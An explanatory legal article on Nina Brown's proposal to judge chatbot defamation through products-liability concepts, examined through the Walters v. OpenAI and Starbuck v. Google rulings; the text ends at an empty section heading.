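# Nina Brown's argument about chatbot defamation and what the court cases show

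## What did Brown argue about chatbots and defamation law?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in their training data. These models sometimes present false content as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. False content about a real person can damage that person's reputation. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) recounts an early example in which ChatGPT accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article from March 2018. Since 2023, several people and at least one company have sued AI developers for defamation in American courts over such output.

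Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, wrote one of the first detailed accounts of how defamation suits over chatbot output might work. In her article *Bots Behaving Badly* (*Journal of Free Speech Law*, 2023), she argued that defamation law fits chatbots poorly because it depends on a speaker's state of mind. She proposed borrowing from products liability, the law on when makers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by defective products.

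### The elements of a defamation claim

A defamatory statement is one that harms someone's reputation. To prove defamation, a plaintiff has to show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication, fault and damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. Publication means any communication to someone other than the subject, as *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) explains, so an answer that a single user reads in a private chat can qualify.

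American courts once applied strict liability in defamation cases, so an innocent mistake was no defense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a modern trend toward requiring at least some fault. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means not spite but that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Calvert (2025), in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, describes this as a subjective test, under which the defendant must have known the statement was false, or been highly aware that it was probably false, when publishing it. For private individuals, the Court's decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets each state choose its own standard as long as it requires some fault. Most states require negligence, a failure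 to take the care that a reasonable publisher would take.

The level of fault also affects what a plaintiff must show about harm. Most states allow a libel claim without proof of any particular financial loss, as the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh noted on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. But under the First Amendment, a private person who proves only negligence, over a statement that touches a matter of public concern, must show damage to reputation and a resulting financial loss or emotional distress.

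### A speaker without a state of mind

Brown began by noting that automated speech had caused trouble before ChatGPT. Google's autocomplete had attached words such as "fraud" and "rapist" to people's names, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay had posted offensive messages within hours of its launch. In each case, as Brown put it, "a human was not pulling levers behind a curtain"; a program written by people had generated the words.

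That creates a problem for the fault element, because a court has to assess mens rea, the state of mind behind an act. Brown thought it would be difficult to attribute a state of mind to a chatbot or its developers. In a passage Calvert quotes, she wrote that "even the most sophisticated chatbots lack mental states." On her account, they cannot act carelessly or recklessly and probably cannot know that information is false.

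The developer is the obvious substitute, but its employees rarely know about any given answer. An editor can read a newspaper story before it runs, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. OpenAI relied on this point in its defense against radio host Mark Walters's lawsuit. If a court treated the law professor in the harassment example as a public figure, the professor would need evidence that OpenAI knew or strongly suspected the accusation was false when ChatGPT produced it. Ordinarily no such evidence exists, because no employee had considered the accusation.

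Other scholars see the same gap. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, said in CJR's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024) that the fault rules presuppose "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind." She still expected courts and legislators to find a way to impose liability.

Brown's point is much stronger for actual malice than for negligence. Negligence concerns conduct, and a company can be careless about a sentence that none of its employees has read. In a 1983 Georgia case that *Law Proofing the Future* cites, a telephone company faced libel liability because its directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." The court did not need to find that anyone at the company believed or disbelieved the slogan. So a chatbot's developer can act carelessly even if the chatbot itself cannot. A private plaintiff would still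 find it hard to say what careful conduct would have looked like, since no reporter skipped a phone call and no editor ignored a warning. Products liability offers an answer to that question.

### Two uses for products liability

The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit shares it. A failure to warn means that the instructions or warnings about a product's risks are inadequate. To prove a design defect, a plaintiff usually points to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable danger. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) cited Brown and urged the court in Walters's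 case to use this test.

Brown considered this body of law well suited to chatbots because it already has ways to assess the fault of designers and manufacturers, and its broad theories adapt easily to new technology. Under it, a court looks at what the developer did earlier, while building and testing the system, and the plaintiff need not show that anyone knew about the particular sentence.

Brown suggested two ways of using products liability. A plaintiff could bring a separate claim for the sale or supply of a defective product, or could sue for defamation in the usual way and use products liability concepts to establish fault. In the second approach, the plaintiff must still prove a false statement, publication and harm, and evidence about the chatbot's design is relevant only to whether the developer was at fault. Most of the objections below apply to the separate claim and leave the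 second approach largely unaffected.

Brown argued that a design defect could exist if a developer built a model "in a way that made it likely to generate defamatory statements." Margot Kaminski (2024), in *Risky Speech Systems*, a review for the online journal Jotwell, lists the examples Brown gave:

- The developer trains the model on flawed datasets full of false content.
- The developer gives sensational content priority over accuracy.
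- The developer takes no steps to make hallucinations less likely.
- The developer fails to test the system.

Some of these examples would be harder to prove than others. Failing to test a model at all would look careless to almost any judge, but the large developers do test their models and work on hallucination, so a real dispute is likely to be about whether they did enough. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that some hallucinations are inevitable and that the law should leave "breathing space" for them. If they are right, a false answer does not by itself prove a defect. The plaintiff has to name a precaution the developer could have taken that would have prevented the answer or made it less likely.

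Volokh also finds design-defect law a helpful analogy for negligence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggested that the software could check that any quotation it attributes to a source appears in the training data. A similar check on citations might have caught the nonexistent *Washington Post* article.

A court would then have to decide whether the precaution was worth its cost. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, which discusses Brown's proposal, favors the Hand formula, a standard test for negligence. A defendant is negligent if

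B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L its size. In the marginal version, the court compares the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it would prevent. For chatbots P is tiny in any one conversation, but a single safeguard can cover millions of conversations, so the formula does not obviously favor developers.

The same article argues that courts should require actual harm, not just a risk of it, and that users should bear the remaining risk once a company has properly warned them, just as a buyer of hot coffee accepts some risk of a burn. The coffee comparison is weak for defamation because the user receives the warning, while the injury falls on someone else who may never have used the program. A warning could still reduce the harm by making users less likely to believe what they read, which is a reason to take it into account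 without treating it as a complete defense.

### Objections to the proposal

Brown's approach requires a court to accept that a chatbot is a product. Courts had not applied products liability to pure speech when *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* appeared in 2023. The standard example is *Winter*, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to hold a publisher liable for a book that misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible. A book is a physical object, but the ideas in it do not count as a product. Brown argued that a chatbot does count as a product, and Kaminski says readers may find this part of the article more or less convincing.

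A federal court in Florida gave a partial answer in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users talk with artificial characters, after her teenage son's suicide. The company moved to dismiss, which means asking the court to end a case early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. It argued that the First Amendment protected the model's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway granted the motion only in part. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," according to the order, as quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. In January 2026 the parties gave notice that they had agreed in principle to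 settle, according to *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case.

*Garcia* probably helps Brown less than it first appears to. Missing age checks can endanger a child whatever the characters say, but a defamatory answer does harm entirely through its content, which Judge Conway excluded. One could reply that training data and testing are choices about the app, which the developer makes before any particular words exist. But R Street's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* identifies a problem for design claims when the alleged defect "cannot be separated from the information being communicated," which describes defamation fairly well. R Street is concerned with lawful speech, however, and defamation is unlawful.

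A developer could also invoke the economic loss rule, which generally stops a plaintiff from using tort law to recover purely financial losses caused by a defective product that has injured nobody and damaged no other property. Damage to reputation often takes the form of lost income or customers, so the rule is a natural defense. Brown concluded that it was not a problem. The rule exists mainly to make disappointed buyers rely on their contracts, and the fact that a person defamed by a chatbot has usually bought nothing from the developer and has no contract to sue on supports her conclusion. The issue hardly arises when a plaintiff sues for defamation and uses design evidence only to prove fault, because the purpose of that claim is to compensate for reputational harm.

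The constitutional objection is harder to answer. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, points out that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over demonstrably false and harmful statements about a real person, so a plaintiff need not show that chatbot output is unprotected speech. But *Gertz* forbids liability without fault, and some forms of products liability require no fault. A strict products claim over a defamatory answer would therefore look like a way around *Gertz*. MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* also warns that developers, who cannot review every output as a newspaper can review every sentence, would turn to crude controls and might block whole subjects.

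Kaminski makes a related point about public figures. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about criminal threats, the Supreme Court rejected a purely objective standard and required courts to consider the speaker's own state of mind. The Court reasoned that people who are unsure where the legal line falls will keep silent about things they are entitled to say, so a demanding intent requirement protects lawful speech near that line. Kaminski describes Brown's proposal as "a sort of hack" to get around the actual malice requirement. She notes that Brown does not really consider whether the current Court would allow it, though Kaminski thinks *Counterman* leaves some room for it.

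This objection has little force against private plaintiffs, since the Constitution already permits liability for negligence and a missing safeguard is evidence of negligence. It is serious for public figures, because a model's poor design does not prove that anyone knew or suspected that a particular statement was false. They would have to use design evidence to prove that the developer consciously disregarded a known danger, which is considerably harder than finding a better design.

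### Tenzer's contrary view

When The Washington Times (2023) asked several scholars about false chatbot output in April 2023, they were already divided between defamation and products liability. Leslie Tenzer (2023), in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, firmly favored defamation. She acknowledged that AI is neither a human nor a legal entity, and that many people think this defeats a plaintiff's case. She disagreed because people and companies create and curate these systems and other people repeat their output, and a court can look for fault in any of them. She concluded that AI "does little to disrupt proof of the dignitary tort" (a wrong against a person's dignity or standing).

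*Law Proofing the Future* takes a similar position, arguing that defamation requires publication by someone with the necessary fault but has never required a human author. A developer would therefore be liable if a defective design led to the defamatory output, or if it learned of the output and kept publishing it despite having a chance to correct the error.

This position is closer to Brown's than the articles' titles suggest. A rule that makes a developer liable in defamation for a defective design is very similar to her use of products liability to measure fault. The two sides disagree about whether judges need to borrow anything from outside defamation law. Tenzer's side has the stronger argument once a victim has complained, because the company then knows about the statement and a court can examine its state of mind in the ordinary way. Volokh's proposed duty to block output after such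 notice also depends on that knowledge. Brown's diagnosis is most persuasive when a public figure sues over an answer that nobody had reported, because the developer has no knowledge to examine and a design error alone does not amount to actual malice.

### How court rulings could test the argument

Brown made three separable claims, and a court could accept one while rejecting another.

| Brown's claim | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
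| --- | --- | --- |
| Defamation law's fault rules fit chatbots poorly | A plaintiff loses because no person at the company knew of the output or doubted it | A court finds fault by ordinary means, for instance because the company ignored a complaint |
| Products liability can serve as a separate claim | A claim for reputational harm from a defective chatbot survives a motion to dismiss | A court holds that the output is not a product, or applies the economic loss rule |
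| Products liability can measure fault within defamation | A judge decides negligence by looking at testing, safeguards, warnings or a safer feasible design | A judge treats design choices as irrelevant, or decides negligence without examining them |

Some outcomes would be uninformative. If a plaintiff loses because no reader took the statement as fact, or because it caused no harm, the court may never have needed to decide whether the developer was at fault. A settlement does not resolve any legal question. A ruling denying a motion to dismiss carries some weight, but the judge has assumed that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the evidence may later show that the developer took reasonable care.

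## Why did Mark Walters lose his case against OpenAI?

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate in Georgia, was the first person to sue an AI developer for defamation over a hallucination, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that someone in the recipient's position would not have read the output as fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could not recover damages. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes these as independent reasons, so any one would have ended the case.

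### The conversation with ChatGPT

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and in May 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. He and Walters had been friends for more than a decade. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then Washington State's attorney general, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what he did next, based on the chat logs and his deposition.

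Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and asked it to summarize the document at a link. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and it first said that it could not read documents online. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT generated a summary of a different dispute, in which an unnamed treasurer of the foundation had supposedly embezzled its money. When he asked again whether it could read the link, ChatGPT said yes and named Mark Walters as the treasurer.

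Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and no such lawsuit existed. Further prompts produced the text of a complaint against him by Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation. Riehl looked up the case number and found an unrelated case. When he asked about news coverage, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, long before the foundation sued. He then called Gottlieb, who said the story was "completely made up." Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). He never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters both typed in the same prompts and could not reproduce it.

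Riehl had twice accepted terms of use that warned users about false output and advised them to check it. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." He also admitted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

### From filing to judgment

Walters sued in June 2023. The case went to federal court and back to Gwinnett County Superior Court, where OpenAI moved to dismiss. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion on January 11, 2024. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) is a page long and gives no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how she read the law. Volokh presumed that she agreed with much of Walters's response in *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy.

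After both sides gathered evidence, OpenAI asked in November 2024 for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no fact that could affect the outcome is in real dispute. Cason granted it on May 19, 2025. Walters did not appeal. Clements (2025) reports in *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* that Walters lacked the resources for a long legal fight. So no higher court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind judges elsewhere, including the Delaware judge in Robby Starbuck's later case against Google.

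### Did the output read as fact?

Under Georgia law, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably understand the output as describing actual facts about him. The judge considered a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position," which helped OpenAI a great deal because Riehl knew far more than a typical user. He had the real complaint, had seen ChatGPT produce made-up answers, and had received a message that it could not open the link. The judge added that Riehl had not believed the output.

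The evidence on that last point was mixed. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted Riehl's testimony: the statements were "very convincing," and "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." Riehl also disbelieved the notice about internet access because later answers contradicted it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected the output described some other lawsuit against Walters, but replied that no reasonable user could have read it that way and that Walters had never pleaded this theory.

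Riehl apparently knew at once that ChatGPT had not summarized the document he gave it. But until he spoke to Gottlieb, he does not seem to have ruled out that someone had accused Walters of theft. Since a judge deciding a summary judgment motion must view the evidence in favor of the party opposing it, the finding about Riehl's belief looks open to challenge. The finding about a reasonable reader is stronger but also has a weakness. According to an extract in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it." But a reporter also checks an anonymous tip before believing it, and the tip is still an accusation of fact.

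Before the ruling, Calvert had warned that if judges accepted OpenAI's argument about disclaimers, suits against AI companies would be "impossible to win" as long as the companies posted enough of them. Walters similarly compared ChatGPT to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by saying it may not be true. Musser and colleagues at New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic cited two cases for this point. In *Harcrow v. Struhar*, a 1999 Georgia case, a speaker's statement that he was not accusing the plaintiffs did not cancel the plain meaning of his accusation. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that adding words such as "in my opinion" does not generally protect a factual accusation. Musser and colleagues also wanted the court to consider OpenAI's marketing, which promoted GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy," and ChatGPT's later description of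 its own invention as a "genuine legal complaint."

The ruling probably does not go as far as Calvert feared. The judge relied on the general disclaimers, but also on Riehl's experience, ChatGPT's refusal to open the link and its cutoff date. The case would be different if a reader saw a false accusation above one line of small print. Tedone also doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight once more people trust AI and use it at work.

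After the ruling, Calvert argued in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) that the outcome encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. In January he had worried that a company that escapes liability has no incentive to improve its product. The two positions are compatible only if a company must take care in order to win. Under this ruling it might not have to, because the finding on meaning was enough by itself for OpenAI to win, and posting a warning is much cheaper than fixing a model.

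### Why the judge found no negligence

To decide whether a publisher was negligent, Georgia courts compare its conduct with that of a reasonable publisher who has the skill and experience normal in the profession. The judge found that Walters had offered "no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" in OpenAI's position would have used, and no evidence that OpenAI fell short of them. Walters wrote very little about negligence in his brief. He asserted that it is ordinarily a question for a jury and that OpenAI had not contested it, although OpenAI's brief had a section on it.

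OpenAI's expert, Jules White, reported that the company had trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then refined them with human feedback to reduce hallucination. He considered it nearly impossible to predict every way a model might err, and said a developer could not feasibly check the accuracy of answers generated in near real time. Walters did not rebut any of this, and the judge accepted White's description of OpenAI's efforts as industry-leading. She also counted the company's warnings as evidence of care.

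Walters had proof that OpenAI knew its models made things up. He quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." His lawyer told the judge that a careful person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements," as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. The judge answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. She reasoned that Walters's theory would impose strict liability, making a developer liable for any false output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors."

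This reasoning resembles products liability in some ways, though the resemblance is an inference, since Loeb & Loeb's detailed account of the order does not mention the judge using products liability. She looked at how OpenAI had trained and refined the model and what it had told users, all before anyone typed a prompt about the foundation. Her rejection of Walters's main theory also has a close counterpart in Georgia design-defect law. Under *Banks v. ICI Americas* (1994), which Musser and colleagues cite, a plaintiff cannot just point to a danger inherent in a product and must identify a safer design that was feasible at the time.

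Design-defect law, however, compares a product with a safer version of itself, whereas the judge mostly compared OpenAI with other AI companies. A company can lead its industry and still leave out an inexpensive safeguard. Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, noted on his blog that OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets its own standard and will likely always meet it, while smaller developers may struggle to. Industry custom matters in design-defect cases too, mainly as evidence of what was feasible. But a plaintiff could answer the "industry-leading" point by showing that a better design was available, and Walters never tried to do so.

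### The New York University clinic's brief

In December 2024 the New York University clinic filed a brief that cited Brown, supported neither party, and proposed a way for the judge to make this comparison openly. In it, Musser and colleagues asked the court to apply the design-defect test to what a developer does before releasing a model. They connected this to defamation law, which already treats a publisher's failure to follow professional custom in checking a story as evidence of negligence. They argued that the relevant customs for a chatbot are those of designing and training the model.

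For the period after a chatbot's release, the brief turned to agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf. An employer can be liable for supervising an employee carelessly, and Microsoft had itself compared language models to employees who are enthusiastic but lack judgment. A developer supervises a chatbot by monitoring its use and filtering its output. OpenAI had reportedly done this for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, after he threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been convicted of bribery. This argument goes beyond the design defects that Brown emphasized, and it suits chatbots well because developers keep changing them after release.

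The proposal did not help Walters much. Musser and colleagues asked whether he had found a specific mistake in design or supervision, or had shown only that OpenAI knew about hallucination in general. If general knowledge were enough, they wrote, releasing any such model would be negligent. They also thought it was unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the output about him.

The judge reached much the same conclusion about general knowledge five months later, but she framed it in terms of what a reasonable publisher does. Neither Loeb & Loeb's account nor the extracts on Goldman's blog show her adopting products liability or agency law. The clinic had more success in getting records unsealed. Neither party objected to its request, and Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened filings that the court had sealed the previous November.

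### Actual malice

The judge held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has joined a public controversy and must prove actual malice for statements connected with it. By his own account, his radio program drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment. Walters argued that there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's false statement. His objection was reasonable, since Georgia courts do not let a defendant create a controversy and then rely on it, but the judge defined the controversy more broadly as gun rights and the Second Amendment.

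Walters later told Clements that OpenAI had successfully "played the public figure card." But his public figure status mattered less than he implied, because he had already lost on negligence, which a private plaintiff would also have had to prove.

OpenAI argued that to prove actual malice, Walters had to identify particular employees who had that state of mind. Walters argued that because the company constantly warned people about falsehoods, it must have known it was publishing them. The judge required knowledge about the particular statement. According to the extracts Calvert published through AEI, the judge found nothing to show that any employee could have known ChatGPT's answer to Riehl was likely to be wrong. Brown had described this difficulty two years earlier.

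Musser and colleagues had objected that OpenAI's position would make actual malice impossible to prove against an AI company. They argued that a court should find actual malice if a developer deliberately trains a model on material it knows is full of damaging falsehoods about certain public figures, or if it receives credible notice of a false statement, can filter it, and does nothing. Neither situation fits this case, because Walters did not tell OpenAI about the error until he sued.

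Goldman reads the order as implying that any effort to reduce hallucination rules out actual malice. If that reading is right, the order goes too far, because a company could work hard to reduce hallucination in general while ignoring one person's documented complaint. But the judge emphasized the particular output, which seems to mean that a plaintiff who had complained about it and been ignored could still prove actual malice.

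### Damages and the weakness of the case

Walters agreed at his deposition that he was not claiming to have been harmed. He relied instead on presumed damages, which Georgia allows without proof of loss when a libel accuses someone of a crime. The judge held that his admission rebutted the presumption. She also ruled that presumed damages required actual malice, which he had not shown, because the statement concerned a matter of public interest. His claim for punitive damages failed for lack of actual malice too, and because he had not first asked for a correction or retraction, as Georgia requires. Walters argued that asking would have been pointless because the only reader already knew the truth. He was probably right, but the reader's knowledge also likely explains why he had no losses.

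Goldman thought Walters should have dropped the suit as soon as he made this admission. He called the case "terrible" and said it offered only limited insight into when AI companies might be liable for hallucinations. That is fair for the rulings on meaning and damages, since few future plaintiffs will have a single skeptical reader and no injury. The negligence ruling is more useful, because any plaintiff who argues that a company was careless just for releasing a fallible model will have to answer the judge's objection that this amounts to strict liability.

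### Would Brown's approach have helped Walters?

A separate products liability claim, the first of Brown's two suggestions, would almost certainly have failed, because it also requires an injury and Walters had conceded he had none.

With her second suggestion, using design evidence to prove fault within a defamation claim, his lawyer would at least have known what to look for. One promising lead in the chat log is that ChatGPT's first response to the link was correct, and it invented a document only after Riehl repeated the request. Walters could have argued that a careful developer would have made the system give the first answer every time a user entered a link it could not open. He would have needed an expert to show that this was feasible by May 2023 and would have prevented the false accusation. Evidence of later improvements would not have been enough. For example, Musser and colleagues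 mention OpenAI's o1 model, which was more accurate because it worked through its reasoning before answering, but OpenAI announced it in September 2024.

Even good evidence that OpenAI could have used a safer design would mainly have helped Walters prove negligence. As a public figure, he would still have had to show that OpenAI knew the statement about him was probably false. His case would also still have been weakened by the fact that the reader checked the story and by his own deposition, in which he denied any harm. That evidence of a safer design would help a private plaintiff much more if her employer had believed the same accusation and fired her.

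## Why was Robby Starbuck's case against Google allowed to proceed?

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, held that he might be able to prove his case, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee, says he began complaining to Google almost two years before he sued, and that its chatbots kept generating accusations that he had committed serious crimes. Mark Walters, by contrast, did not tell OpenAI about the false story until he sued.

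### What Starbuck alleges

The complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), written by Starbuck's lawyers Andrew Russell, Krista Baughman and colleagues, lists 22 false statements that it attributes to Google's AI tools, mainly Gemini and Gemma, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The alleged statements include claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had joined the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. The tools also allegedly invented sources, including a *Wall Street Journal* article under a real reporter's name. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

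Starbuck first complained to Google about Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. In December 2023 he learned that Bard had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee asked him to email her the details. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent notices that Google's legal department received, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. The earliest statement he sued over came two days after the second notice.

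All 22 statements in the case date from 2025, and the earlier Bard episode matters only as evidence that Google had been warned. When Starbuck sued, however, a Google spokesman said most of his claims concerned Bard errors the company had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Claims Journal also described the July ruling as one about Bard.

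Two other allegations rest on Gemini's output. In September 2025 it generated a statement that it had delivered false information about Starbuck to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users." Its output also described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh called these supposed admissions "red herrings" because he does not think an AI's statements about facts are evidence of those facts. He is probably right, since a model that can invent a newspaper article can also invent a user count. Adams nevertheless relied on both statements.

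### A test of possibility

A claim in federal court must be plausible to survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware courts ask only whether recovery is "reasonably conceivable," a standard the state's Supreme Court has described as closer to mere possibility. Google argued that defamation plaintiffs must meet a higher standard and cited two Delaware decisions. Adams traced that idea to federal cases in Washington, D.C., and found no Delaware authority that clearly raised the standard. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discussed the state's "unusually permissive pleading rules" in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), recorded six days after the ruling.

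Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output "can be defamatory," so Adams did not decide that question. She called this area "murky waters" and took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable.

### Publication and damages

Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the 22 statements or in what circumstances. He alleges that the recipients included his children and colleagues, and he describes two encounters in 2025. In one, a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up on Google AI asked him whether the assault accusations were true. In the other, a stranger believed, also because of Google AI, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name these two people, and that their accounts were enough to allege that Google AI had shown them whatever statements they read. But Starbuck does not say when they read them,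 so they may not have seen any of the 22 statements.

Adams found "the necessary link" in the figure of 2.8 million users that Gemini gave. Google objected that Starbuck portrayed its AI's output as routinely false but asked the court to believe this figure. She answered that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI's output was never true. She wrote that it was at least possible that the AI tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had given the number without improper manipulation by Starbuck. She then inferred that some of those users had received the 22 statements.

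This is the weakest step in the ruling, because one can doubt a chatbot's count of its own readers without believing that everything it generates is false. Even an accurate count of people who saw some falsehood about Starbuck would not show that anyone besides him saw these particular ones. His lawyers had a better allegation, that a third party had entered the queries behind some of the August 15 output, but Adams did not discuss it. The issue now moves to discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that identifying the two strangers was "probably our problem at that stage."

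On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply. Delaware lets a plaintiff sue over certain especially harmful accusations without proving financial loss, while Tennessee never presumes damages. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee's highest court has held that emotional distress can be enough. Starbuck says he fears attacks on his family, and that death threats and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, have made this fear worse. Walters, by contrast, had conceded that he suffered no harm.

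### Why *Walters* did not help Google

Google relied on the Georgia ruling to challenge publication and actual malice. Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had decided the case at summary judgment, after hearing from the reader and an expert whom Walters did not rebut. Adams had only Starbuck's complaint. She reasoned that requiring the same detail from him would force plaintiffs to carry out discovery before it had begun.

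The two states' laws also differ. The Georgia judge counted the only reader's disbelief in the output against Walters. In Delaware, a plaintiff has to show only that a third party "would understand" the statement as defamatory, so a reader's skepticism does not defeat the claim, although it could reduce the damages.

Disclaimers had helped OpenAI a great deal. Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of its own disclaimers, which means accepting their contents without the usual proof. She declined because she could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a warning about accuracy affects a claim of deliberate falsehood, and she left that question for later. Volokh had argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that companies probably should post such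 warnings but that doing so does not make them immune from libel suits.

She also relied on prior notice. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about falsehoods concerning him before any of the 22 statements appeared, whereas Walters could show only that OpenAI knew its model made things up.

### Whose state of mind counts?

For the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind, and knowledge elsewhere in the company is not enough. Adams quoted this rule from *Page v. Oath*, a 2022 Delaware Supreme Court decision that requires the state of mind to be "brought home" to those people.

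At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and the editor, but a chatbot's answer has neither, so the rule raises the same difficulty Brown identified. Google similarly objected that Starbuck's notices went to its legal department and not to the engineers responsible for the output. Adams cited a "dearth of caselaw" on how the rule applies to AI. She was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the output, especially since managing such a system is a team effort.

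If the responsible people are those "policing" a chatbot, a plaintiff no longer needs to find an author. Developers employ people who decide what a system should filter, and the New York University clinic's brief in Walters's case similarly compared developers to supervisors. But Adams was describing what Starbuck might be able to prove, and Google can still argue that the rule requires more.

Some of the usual evidence of actual malice is weaker in chatbot cases. Adams noted that courts treat invented sources as a sign of actual malice, and she counted the nonexistent articles in Starbuck's favor. Invented sources are evidence against a reporter because the reporter knows they are fake, but perhaps no employee knows when a model invents one.

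She also refused to disregard the X posts about Bard, because Bard and Gemini "may share a defamatory design." This gives design a role in proving fault, as Brown had proposed. But Brown was concerned with developers who build or test a model badly, while Starbuck alleges that Google built its AI to defame people like him. Apart from Gemini's own statement, his lawyers' main support for this is that Bard generated arguments for executing him but refused a similar request about another political figure, "AOC." One such comparison proves little, since a model can respond differently to small changes in a prompt. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck's theory might be "sensational," a word Calvert also used for it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), but she would not reject it before discovery.

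### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

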